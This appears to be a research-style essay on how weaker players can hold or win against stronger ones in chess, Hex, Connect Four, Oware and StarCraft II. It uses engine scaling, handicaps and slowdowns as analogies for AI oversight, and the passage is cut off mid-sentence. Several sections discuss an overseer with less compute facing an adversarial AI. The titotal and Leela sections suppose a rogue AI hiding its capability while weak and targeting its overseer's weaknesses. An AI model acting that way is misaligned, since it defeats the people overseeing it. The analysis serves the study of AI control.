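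A reader of Felten's post proposed a way to test engines without rating lists. Databases give the correct result for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so testers could make engines play these positions without the databases and count their mistakes. This would measure how far the engines are from perfect play, but only in endgames.

### Why grandmasters lose a drawn game

Chess is probably also a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it as Schaeffer's team did for checkers. Wilhelm Steinitz, who became the first world champion in 1886, wrote that experts agreed on this. Yet three quarters of the games in his title match had a winner, compared with under a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. The starting position was the same, but the players had become more accurate.

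Even the best human players are not accurate enough against engines. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* compares Stockfish's rating of about 3700 with the human record of 2882, set by Magnus Carlsen. If the ratings were directly comparable, the 818-point gap would give Carlsen at his peak about one point in a hundred games, probably from two draws. They come from different lists, so the exact odds are uncertain, but the engine would clearly win. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 to an engine at fast chess even with an extra knight.

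A simple model shows how a drawn game can be so hard to draw. Suppose the defender has a chance p of making a decisive error on each move, meaning a move that turns a drawn position into a lost one, and that the opponent punishes every such error. The defender holds for n moves only by avoiding an error on all of them, so

chance of holding = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a player has an independent 1% chance of error on each move, the chance of playing 60 moves without an error is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Reducing the chance of error to 0.1% per move raises this to about 94%.

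| Chance of a decisive error per move | Holds for 60 moves | Holds for 120 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

A player who finds a safe move 99 times in 100 will lose nearly half of these games. To hold nine games in ten, the defender can make only one decisive error in about 570 moves. The stronger side can also give the defender more chances to go wrong by prolonging the game, as Edwards did against Osipov.

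The model unrealistically assumes that errors are independent, so that one difficult move doesn't make the next more difficult, and that the opponent can't raise the error rate. Carlsen's championship games give a rough idea of how badly the model fails. If neither player makes a decisive error in 75% of 60-move games, which have 120 moves counting both sides, then the error rate per move, p, is about 0.24%. The model predicts that a player with that error rate would hold 87% of games against any opponent. But holding only 2% against Stockfish would require an error rate of about 6.3%, about 26 times higher.

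Part of this difference arises because a grandmaster may not notice an opponent's losing move, and the game can still end in a draw that the calculation counts as free of errors. Stockfish exploits such moves far more often. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the positions that a strong opponent creates. Like a tic-tac-toe player who opens in the corner, a chess engine can keep choosing lines in which most natural replies lose.

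Participants in the Lichess thread disagreed about whether losing takes many small inaccuracies or a single mistake. Both can be right, because a single move turns the draw into a loss, but earlier inaccuracies may have left the defender with very few safe moves by then.

Clustered errors can help the defender. Suppose half of all games are easy, with no chance of error, and the other half have a 2% chance of error on every move. The average is still 1%, but the defender holds in about 65% of 60-move games, compared with 55% when every move has a 1% chance of error. However, a strong opponent will try to steer for the hard games, and if it always succeeds, the defender holds only 30%.

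Defenders can also steer the game toward a draw. Playing Black in the final, Edwards chose forcing lines with early exchanges, where an engine could find a clear path to a draw, and drew all eight games. With White, Edwards kept as many pieces as possible on the board, hoping the opponent's engine would misjudge a long plan.

### Fortresses

In some chess positions, called fortresses, a beginner can draw against any engine. The defender may be a queen or several pieces behind, but has blocked every route the attacker could use to break in, and only needs to move a piece back and forth until the game is drawn.

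*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes one from an April 2025 game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine. Stockfish had a strong attack and scored the position as practically a certain win. Leela gave up its queen, leaving Stockfish's queen and rooks with no way into Leela's position. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than thirty moves, then sacrificed a rook to open a path, but Leela's remaining pieces still covered every square the queen needed. The game was drawn after 132 moves.

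In the model, a fortress brings the defender's error rate close to zero and stops the opponent from raising it. The defender doesn't need to understand what the attacker is planning, because a short rule (keep these squares covered and move the king) works against every plan. Extra search doesn't help the attacker, because there is no winning line. The pairing strategy for five-in-a-row works for the same reason, but the defender can use it from the first move, whereas a chess player has to reach a fortress first.

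Reaching a fortress can take a great deal of skill. Leela had to find the idea before giving up its queen, and Stockfish, one of the strongest engines ever made, did not evaluate the resulting position as a draw. According to a reader of the post on Stockfish's limitations, its developers have given fortresses little attention because they are rare and detecting them hasn't improved the engine's play enough to justify the added complexity.

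A stronger player who recognises a fortress in time can often prevent it. In a junior tournament in 1970, Laszlo Hazai, in a difficult position, offered his queen for a knight. His opponent, Arshak Petrosian, took the queen at once. Hazai then closed the last gap with a few exact pawn moves and moved his king back and forth between two squares until the players agreed a draw. Later analysis found that Petrosian could have won by preparing the capture before taking the queen.

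## Hex and other board games learned by self-play

Hex has no draws, so a weaker player can't aim for one as they can in chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to join one pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Stones never move or leave the board. Once the board is full, exactly one player has a chain, because the only way to block every path between two sides is to build a chain between the other two.

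Zermelo's theorem therefore implies that one player can force a win. John Nash proved around 1949 that this is the first player. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if moving second, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't give the winning moves, but by 2013 researchers had used computers to solve every opening on boards up to nine by nine.

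So against a perfect opponent, a weaker Hex player can hold only by moving first and never making a losing move.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and an untrained neural network. For any position, the network produces a probability p for each legal move and a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

Before moving, the program looks ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It follows a line of possible moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, runs the network on that position, and then starts again from the top. At each step down the line it takes the move with the highest total of

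average value found so far + c × p × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move),

where c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network considers promising but the search has rarely tried, and it fades as the visits add up. After perhaps a few hundred of these trips, the program generally plays the move it has visited most.

The program trains on games it plays against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network so that v comes closer to the actual result and the probabilities p come closer to the share of visits each move received. The network learns to guess in one step what the search took hundreds of steps to find. This improves the next search, which then produces better games to learn from.

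More training compute allows more self-play games or a larger network, and more test-time compute allows a longer search before each move.

### Seven times more compute for each step in board size

Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved about 2,800 snapshots during training, and calculated ratings from games between the snapshots. Jones anchored the ratings to MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards this small, and set perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings. The players met in pairs of games and swapped colours, because moving first is a large advantage. Two perfect players each win the game in which they move first, so they split the pair 1–1.

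Perfect play is rated zero on this scale. Against a perfect opponent, a player who moves second always loses, and one who moves first wins only by making no losing move. A player who avoids losing moves in half of their games as first player scores 25% overall, which corresponds to a rating of about −190.

On each board, ratings start out flat because a small amount of training teaches the network almost nothing. They then rise in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of training compute, and flatten again at perfect play. The fitted slope is 510 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 150 for each doubling, and it is about the same on every board size.

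Top chess engines gain far fewer Elo points from a doubling of compute, largely because most of their games are drawn. In Hex, which has no draws, a 150-point advantage means about 2.4 wins per loss, whereas Stockfish 14 had 5.2 wins per loss with twice its opponent's thinking time. The comparison is loose because Jones varied training and the chess testers varied thinking time, but a doubling does not obviously help more in Hex than in chess.

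Each step in board size, such as from 6×6 to 7×7, multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, but the compute needed before ratings start to rise by only four. Over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, the compute needed for perfect play grows about 118,000 times, and the compute needed for the first signs of improvement grows about 4,100 times. If the slope stays constant, each step also adds about 120 points to the rating gap between the starting level and perfect play. These patterns are regular enough that Jones could predict results on larger boards from low-compute experiments on smaller ones.

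Shrinking the game may also help a weaker player. Suppose an adversary has just enough training compute to play perfectly on a 9×9 board, and an overseer has one hundredth as much. Perfect play on 7×7 takes about 1/49 as much compute as on 9×9, so the overseer falls short there by a factor of two, or roughly 150 points. Perfect play on 6×6 takes about 1/343 as much, so the overseer has more than enough. The adversary's extra compute then gives it no advantage, although the overseer still has to move first to be sure of winning.

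### A contest of random numbers

Jones credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with a toy model of the rising part of the curve. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins.

Suppose one player draws a numbers and the other draws b, all from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have no chance of happening. Each of the a + b numbers is equally likely to be the highest. Since a of them belong to the first player,

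chance that the first player wins = a / (a + b).

The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. The win probability follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with each player's strength equal to its compute, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two games in three. Twice as much compute is worth about 120 rating points, and ten times as much is worth exactly 400.

Jones's fitted slope is steeper. At 150 points per doubling, the player with twice the compute wins about 70% of games instead of 67%. That looks like a small difference, but it grows with the compute ratio. An overseer with one hundredth of the adversary's compute wins 1/101 of contests in the random-number model, or about 1%. At 500 points per tenfold increase, the gap is 1,000 points, and the overseer wins

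1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) = 1/317,

or about 0.3%, with no draws to improve its chance of holding.

By the same formulas, an overseer would need 99 times the adversary's compute to win 99% of contests in the random-number model, and about 40 times at Jones's slope. To win 99.9%, it would need 999 times and about 250 times, respectively. If real oversight resembled the middle of Jones's curve, weak overseers would have almost no chance of winning, and even strong ones would be unreliable.

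The model treats draws as independent, so it leaves out anything a player could learn from earlier ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove the 400-point result as a theorem about keeping the best of several independent attempts, and use it as a baseline for AI agents. A system that gains more than 400 points from ten times the compute is doing better than it would by starting afresh each time and keeping the best result.

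Four AI agents attempted fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up code, with up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that the models read or write) per attempt. Several agents beat the 400-point line at first, but at the largest budgets all four had fallen below it on the combined results. On one packing problem, three separate runs that shared the 100 million tokens beat a single long run by 264 points and ten short runs by 355. By contrast, the strongest human entrants in programming contests lasting ten to fourteen days gained more from later doublings of time than from earlier ones. The random-number model is thus a useful reference line, but players' results can depart from it.

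### Trading training for thinking time

Jones also found that a player with ten times as much training compute needs only about one fifteenth of the test-time compute to play equally well. At that rate, a player with one hundredth of its rival's training compute would need about 225 (15 × 15) times as much test-time compute to keep up.

Training can replace search only until the search has shrunk to a single node. The program then runs its network once on the current position and moves, so further training can make it stronger but can't reduce the search any more. Search can also replace only so much training, because in Jones's experiments the gains from longer search eventually level off. A poorly trained player may therefore be unable to reach the top level however long it searches, much as extra time failed to correct the old chess engine Houdini's bad evaluations.

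Still, search can make a small network much stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network trained from scratch in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Without search, it is rated 1,658 on a scale set by Stockfish 13 at fixed amounts of search. With 100,000 searches per move, it reaches 3,251. If playing without search counts as one search, the gain averages about 96 points per doubling over more than sixteen doublings.

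When thinking time is short, a smaller network can be a better choice than a larger one, because each run takes less compute and it can examine more positions. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports that, among fully trained Connect Four players with the same test-time compute, larger networks played better up to a point, and then the trend broke. The break tended to come at a larger network size when the players had more test-time compute.

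The rate at which training compute can replace search compute matters to an overseer because training happens once, while search uses compute on every check. An overseer that makes few checks can search for a long time on each one, but one that has to check millions of outputs would probably do better to put more compute into training.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros mainly study training compute, using Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a six-by-six board, rotate one quarter of the board after each placement, and try to line up five. Both games allow draws, but the first player can force a win in either. Players have up to 288 choices per turn in Pentago and at most seven in Connect Four.

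Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players with many network sizes, repeated each training run six times, and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. They found that in both games, Bradley–Terry strength grew in proportion to compute raised to the power α = 0.55, or roughly as the square root of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 400α rating points, which is 220 points here, or 66 per doubling.

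When training length was not the bottleneck, strength grew as network size to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. If strength also grows as compute^0.55, the best network size for a given compute budget should grow as compute^(0.55/0.88), or roughly compute^0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times larger. By this rule, DeepMind's networks for Go and chess were up to a hundred times too small, although Neumann and Gros warn that the rule may not hold for such large games.

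In both games, the line stays straight until play is nearly perfect. The largest Connect Four networks came within ten points of a program that solves the game exactly. For Pentago, the benchmark was the best trained player, given ten times its usual search and a four-terabyte database of perfect early-game moves. Players trained by self-play may share blind spots, as Go programs did, so Neumann and Gros also rated the Connect Four players using only games against deliberately weakened versions of the solver. This barely changed the network-size exponent.

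Jones's Hex results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3, more than twice the one Neumann and Gros found. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It may come from the games themselves, or from Jones making networks both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros only made them wider.

A newer study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), suggests that straight lines of this kind also appear in single-player games. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To rate the agents, they ran all of them on the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. The lines predicted ratings well for runs with up to a hundred times more compute, but average scores were much harder to predict.

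The table applies each slope to the overseer with one hundredth of the compute. The Oware figure comes from an appendix to Neumann and Gros.

| Contest | Rating points per tenfold compute | Per doubling | Expected score with 1/100 of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number model | 400 | 120 | 1% |
| Hex | 500 | 150 | 0.3% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 66 | 7% |
| Oware | 148 | 45 | 15% |
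| Starpilot | 241 | 73 | 6% |
| Craftax | 224 | 67 | 7% |

The weaker side does badly in all of these games, but up to fifty times better in some than in others. These figures assume that both sides are in the range where playing strength rises steadily with compute. Compute matters much less if both are close to perfect play.

### When larger networks get worse

Oware is a traditional African game in which players scoop seeds from a pit, sow them one by one into the following pits, and capture seeds from the opponent's side. Its slope in the table is probably too low, because Neumann and Gros could not train the players for long enough and their largest networks played worse than smaller ones. A larger network can represent every strategy that a smaller one can, so the worse play must be due to a problem in training.

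A follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), found the same pattern in checkers, where ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In Oware, another set of players trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play does not explain the pattern in that game.

Neumann and Gros begin their explanation with how often each position occurs in training. In Connect Four, the board fills up and the number of possible positions keeps growing, so the most common positions are all early ones. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces, so many games reach the same few nearly empty boards. When they ranked Oware positions by frequency, the hundred most common were all openings. From about 164th place onwards, more than 80% were endgames.

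Small networks have room to learn only the openings. Larger ones also learn the endgames, but they become less accurate on the openings, which matter much more. A short search can find the right move in most endgames anyway. During training, the largest Oware network got better at evaluating openings and then got worse, while its evaluation of endgames kept improving. Neumann and Gros suspect that the network forgets openings because their values keep shifting as the players improve, whereas the values of endgames hardly change.

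The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because leaving late positions out of the training data did not fix the problem. In the earlier paper, Neumann and Gros had attributed it to the program representing an Oware board as a list of seed counts instead of ones and zeros. On a toy problem with a similar fault, large networks trained well once the program accepted a new network only if it beat the old one.

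Either way, this kind of plateau gives an overseer little reassurance. An adversary that already plays Hex perfectly cannot get stronger, but in Oware, someone who fixes the training method might gain a lot of strength without more compute. Zheng and colleagues also found that the best network size in Craftax did not rise steadily with compute, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

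### Gaps that close and gaps that last

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that if compute keeps getting cheaper for everyone, whether a system with a small budget eventually catches up with one whose budget keeps growing depends on the measure of performance.

Suppose two developers start with the same compute, C. The poorer one's compute grows by a factor of a every year, thanks to better hardware and algorithms. The richer one also spends more each year, so its compute grows by a larger factor, b. Let P be a measure of performance that never falls as compute rises. Fogelson and colleagues call P "meek" if

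P(bᵗC) − P(aᵗC) → 0 as the number of years t grows,

for any such a and b and any starting point. If the gap doesn't vanish, they call the measure "mighty".

Every bounded measure is provably meek, because both developers' performance keeps rising towards the same least upper bound and the difference between them shrinks to zero. An unbounded measure can also be meek, but under mild conditions only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

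If Bradley–Terry strength in a game keeps growing as a power of compute, the Elo rating rises in a straight line against log compute. Neither measure then has a ceiling, so both are mighty. The chance of beating a fixed opponent is meek because it cannot exceed 100%. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer could hardly beat the champion more often.

In an example using the random-number model, the poorer developer's compute doubles every year and the richer one's quadruples. Both start with strength 1 and play a fixed opponent of strength 1,000.

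| Years | Poorer beats the fixed opponent | Richer beats the fixed opponent | Poorer beats richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 | 11% | 94% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 51% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.0001% |

Against the fixed opponent, the gap widens to about 83 percentage points after seven years and then closes. The theorem covers only the long-run outcome, so a gap that eventually closes may widen for years first. When the two developers' systems play each other, the poorer developer falls further behind every year.

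The theorem on bounded measures doesn't apply to that last column, even though a win rate can't exceed 100%, because the column shows a contest between two growing systems. Fogelson and colleagues exclude rewards that depend on who is ahead, since their framework treats performance as a function of one system's compute. The last column describes the situation of an overseer whose adversary keeps improving, while the first describes that of an overseer with a fixed task, such as catching a known kind of mistake.

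The side with less compute does better in games where perfect play is within reach. On Jones's Hex boards, ratings stop at zero, the rating of perfect play, so even two rivals that both keep adding compute end up winning one game each per pair. Every finite game has perfect play, but on a large enough board players may never get near it, and ratings will then behave as if they had no limit.

The choice of measure also matters when the overseer has to avoid errors over a long task. A system with an independent 1% chance of error per step gets through 69 steps without an error about half the time, while one with a 0.1% chance gets through about 690. If both error rates fall tenfold, the gap between them shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, but the gap between the task lengths the systems can handle grows from about 620 steps to 6,200. Because error rates can't fall below zero but task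 length has no upper limit, a weaker overseer could almost match the stronger system's error rate and still fall further and further behind in the length of task it can handle.

For some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, most of the harm may come once a system passes a fixed threshold. Systems built with little compute would then eventually become dangerous too, and limits on compute would only delay this. Other dangerous abilities, such as reaching many targets or adapting quickly to a defender, have no obvious ceiling.

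Fogelson and colleagues say explicitly that none of this settles whether attackers or defenders gain. The two sides may need different skills, which might not be measurable on the same scale. One system might be slightly better at finding security flaws and another at repairing them, and the outcome depends on how those abilities interact. The theorem can help predict whether knowledge of computer security will spread to cheap systems, but attackers and defenders could both use that knowledge.

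## Handicaps: missing pieces and slower moves

A player with a hundredth of its opponent's compute loses most games of Hex, Connect Four or Pentago from an even start. Chess players have long balanced mismatches by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, a handicap they call odds. The handicap needed to make a game fair measures the gap in skill. An overseer might have comparable advantages over a stronger system, such as more resources or more time to think.

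### Stockfish without its queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried several handicaps against Stockfish 14, which took about a second per move. titotal is rated about 1100 and the engine about 3550, so under the Elo formula titotal would be expected to score about one point in 1.3 million games from an even start.

When Stockfish began without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win one. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

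The difference between the rook and the two bishops is surprising, because a rook is usually counted as five pawns and two bishops as six. titotal attributes this to the rook starting in the corner and doing little until late in the game. In the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and most of the advantage had gone by the time the extra rook could join in. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), from the team behind the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero, uses values that fit this explanation, counting a missing rook as 4.6 pawns and a missing pair of bishops as 7.

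titotal's plan was to avoid large blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. With Stockfish's queen gone, titotal starts with 39 points of material against 30, or 30% more. If the players trade off all their bishops and knights, titotal has 27 against 18, or 50% more. In general, if the weaker player is ahead by d points and the opponent has m, then

ratio of forces = (m + d) / m = 1 + d/m,

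which grows as m shrinks. Trades also remove the pieces that an opponent needs for setting traps, so the weaker player is less likely to make a decisive error on each later move.

An extra piece is worth fewer rating points to weaker players, who are less able to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who was rated about 2400 and could start without a knight and have an even game against a player rated 1800. Kaufman guessed that an 1800 could give the same handicap to a 1400, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900. Among eight-year-olds, an extra knight may be worth only 50 rating points, because one of the players will soon lose a piece anyway.

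titotal used the experiment to answer Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. An amateur can beat a grandmaster, titotal replied, with an extra queen, and people who discovered a rogue AI early would have an enormous advantage in resources. One reader objected that a capable AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so people might never get to use that advantage. Strategy games also offer a counterexample, since people reliably beat computer opponents that start with extra resources.

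### An engine that expects mistakes

Another objection is that titotal's results may show how badly Stockfish plays without a queen, but little about how well an engine could play without one. Stockfish's search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. Without a queen, nearly every move loses against best replies, so nothing in the search favors a trap that an amateur would fall into over a quiet move that loses slightly more slowly.

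Leela's developers built versions that try to exploit human mistakes. Kaufman describes the training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and another team member has also described it. A network plays with pieces missing against a second network that imitates human players, and the two never swap sides, so the first learns which good replies people tend to miss. Each version needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, rather than the millions it would have taken from scratch, because the team started from networks that already played chess well.

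Leela's ordinary search then partly undid this training. When the search examines a trap for long enough, it finds the reply that refutes the trap and spends more and more of its visits on that reply. Leela then rejects the trap, even though a human opponent would probably have missed the reply.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) fixed this by changing how the search treats the opponent's moves. The search chooses among the opponent's replies in the usual way until it has visited a position a set number of times. It then freezes each reply's share of those visits and picks replies at random in those proportions. The search of Leela's own moves is unchanged. Leela can therefore search for longer without modelling an opponent that also searches for longer.

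Joshi tested both methods without a queen against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search at queen odds, going from 800 positions a move to 20,000 made Leela's results worse. The cause was a wrong assumption about the opponent, but an experimenter who saw only those results might conclude that compute stops helping at queen odds. Before changing the search, the developers had deliberately limited Leela to about 800 positions a move. The new search gained about 150 rating points against people online.

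### Grandmasters with an extra knight or rook

Specialised training made a large difference against grandmasters too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two matches in which Leela played without a knight. In March 2024, using an ordinary network with adjusted settings, it scored 1.5 out of 6 against David Navara in games of three minutes plus two seconds a move. In December, with a specialised network, it scored 8 out of 10 at the same speed against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. Liang also played four slower games and lost none.

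Older engines struggled against grandmasters at slower speeds when the engine started without a knight. According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the best result before Leela's with 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. Leela won 14 of 18 games at that speed in an unofficial match against Aleksandr Lenderman.

Leela and Stockfish differ even more at queen odds. In Restrepo's forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), Kaufman estimated that Leela without a queen was an even match for a player rated about 2355 in games of at least ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Another member, rated 1400, had lost every game at 15 minutes plus three seconds a move. titotal's score of about 90% implies that Stockfish without a queen played at roughly a 700 level. The comparison rests on ten games and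 loose rating conversions, but the gap is about 1,600 points, so even a large error would not close it.

The table gives results for the specialised versions. Kaufman posted the results against Benjamin and Fabiano Caruana, and those of the one-minute games, in Blass's thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The rook-odds results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

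| Leela's missing piece | Human's time | Human players | Won | Drew | Lost | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | Caruana, then world no. 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Liang | 0 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Lenderman | 2 | 2 | 14 | 22% |
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Benjamin (2473) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 88% |
| Rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the top 50 | 9 | 11 | 39 | 34% |
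| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Jerusalem players (average 2166) | 5 | 8 | 18 | 42% |
| Queen | 1 min | Players over 3000 at one-minute chess on Lichess | 58 | 50 | 338 | 24% |

Time mattered at least as much as skill. Benjamin held seven of eight games with an hour, while Caruana, a much stronger player, held one of nine with three minutes. Leela took only a second or so per move against Benjamin, who won two of three games on the first day. Its developers then raised its search limit by half, and it did better from then on, though Kaufman thought this could be a coincidence.

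The rook-odds results give a rough estimate of how much extra thinking time helps a person. Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. In a 60-move game, a player gets about five minutes at the fast speed and two hours at the slow one. That is 24 times as long, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling is worth about 130 rating points. The Jerusalem players, who played the slow games, were mostly young and probably better than their ratings, which would exaggerate the difference. Counting only the titled players among them gives about 107 points per doubling, still far more than the 10 or so that top engines gain from doubling their processor cores.

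Even with two hours and an extra rook, the Jerusalem players had to be very accurate to win. Lichess scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. Nobody won with a score below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at this speed Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it gives rook odds and 2600 when it gives knight odds.

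### Playing for a draw against Leela

Draws may be easier to get than these scores suggest. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, with $300 for the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 games. Grandmasters and international masters (the title below grandmaster) played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames with an extra piece. They found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela usually repeated moves when it was still far behind, but a draw did little to help them win the prize.

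Playing for draws had already helped a much weaker player against Leela. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Hikaru Nakamura played 14 fast games against Leela at rook odds, winning two, drawing five and losing seven. Pablo Restrepo, an enthusiast from the same forum with a Lichess rating of 2082, then played 14 games at the same speed and had White in 11 of them, compared with Nakamura's eight. In several games Restrepo blocked the position with pawns and moved the king back and forth between two squares, once for most of a hundred moves, which is close to the fortress idea. Restrepo drew five games, as many as Nakamura, but lost the other nine, so the method was hardly reliable.

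Leela's online record probably makes it look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025), a collection of its Lichess games sorted by handicap, speed and opponent's rating, suggests two reasons. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing carry on. Opponents also tend to move quickly because Leela does. A reader added that people may resign early, since the games don't affect their ratings. The prize money in Jerusalem should have reduced these problems.

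Leela could also improve. Its training used a model of human players in general, and a version that studied one opponent's past games could target that person's weaknesses. An AI system that had watched its overseer make thousands of decisions could likewise target the overseer's weaknesses.

### Slowing the stronger player

Speed matters more in games where players don't take turns. Lester Leong, who has suggested slowing AI systems down so that weaker ones can supervise them, tried this in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather minerals, build bases and command armies. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo received written summaries of the game and replied with lists of actions, which went into a queue so that it could keep acting for a while between replies.

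In earlier tests, the game paused while the model thought, and the model won about half its games against the fifth level of the built-in computer opponent. When the game no longer paused, the model won none. Leong therefore switched to the weakest level, a simple program that follows fixed rules, and added delays to the model's normal response time of about 6.2 seconds.

| Response time | Compared with normal | Wins in 10 games |
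|---|---|---|
| 6.2 seconds | 1× | 10 |
| 12.3 seconds | 2× | 10 |
| 18.5 seconds | 3× | 9 |
| 24.6 seconds | 4× | 7 |
| 30.8 seconds | 5× | 2 |
| 36.9 seconds | 6× | 0 |

The overall drop is far too large to be chance, but ten games at each speed are too few to show exactly where it happens. Seven wins out of ten is compatible with a true win rate from 35% to 93%.

A log from one of the lost games makes it hard to accept Leong's view that the model made good decisions throughout and lost because it couldn't react in time. Nearly 14 minutes in, the model had 12,120 unspent minerals and no army except its 32 workers, and it still described the game as being in an early stage. Spending those minerals on defences would have reduced its need to react quickly.

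One reader objected that nobody had trained the model to play at any of these speeds, so it didn't know how a slow player should play. A slow player would do better to rely on automatic defences, build up its economy and plan further ahead. The reader argued that testing agents at a speed they have never practised makes them look weaker, and so safer, than they are, and proposed training small agents from scratch at many speed ratios, on something as simple as Pong. Leong replied that a model that reasons well might notice it was too slow and change its strategy without any training.

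Stockfish without its queen has the same problem, and Leela's experience supports the objection in that case, because training for the handicap recovered a lot of strength. Training would probably help slowed agents too, but only up to a point. If an attack begins and ends between two of an agent's moves, the agent can prepare for it but can't respond to it, however clever it is.

### What extra thinking time buys

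A chess position doesn't change while a player thinks, so an engine that moves slowly plays no worse if it can calculate as much as before. The slower pace can still help the weaker side by giving it more time to check each move, which is closer to what Leong has in mind for AI. Leong doesn't think slow hardware alone would contain a superintelligent system, because the system would eventually have enough time to find a way out.

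For a player who checks every possibility, extra time buys very little. If each position offers b moves, looking d plies ahead takes about bᵈ steps, so with N steps

depth = log N / log b.

With 35 moves per position and 10¹⁸ steps, the search depth is 18/log₁₀ 35, or about 12 plies, which is six moves by each side. A thousand times as many steps would add fewer than two plies. Searching a whole game of 40 moves a side this way would take about 10¹²³ steps. A person who examined one position a second would need 12 hours to look three plies ahead, 17 days for four plies and 20 months for five.

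Stockfish averages 1.5 moves per ply in its deepest searches, and at that rate a thousand times as much time adds about 17 plies. But this depends on skipping the right moves, and a weaker player may lack the judgement to do that, which is partly why old engines can still lose to new ones even with a hundred times as long to think. If the weaker player checks every move instead, it needs 35 times as long to find a trap that its opponent hides one ply deeper.

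Reducing the number of moves helps far more than adding time. With ten moves per position instead of 35, the same 10¹⁸ steps reach 18 plies. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela within about ten attempts when Leela started without its bishops and knights. The reader explained that after enough trades, Leela had so few possible moves that checking each one for danger was practical.

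## Poker and Go: a guaranteed result versus strength on average

In matching pennies, two players each secretly set a coin to heads or tails and then show it. One player wins a penny if the coins match, and the other wins a penny if they differ. A player who tosses the coin instead of choosing breaks even on average against anybody. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, the coins match with probability

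q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2,

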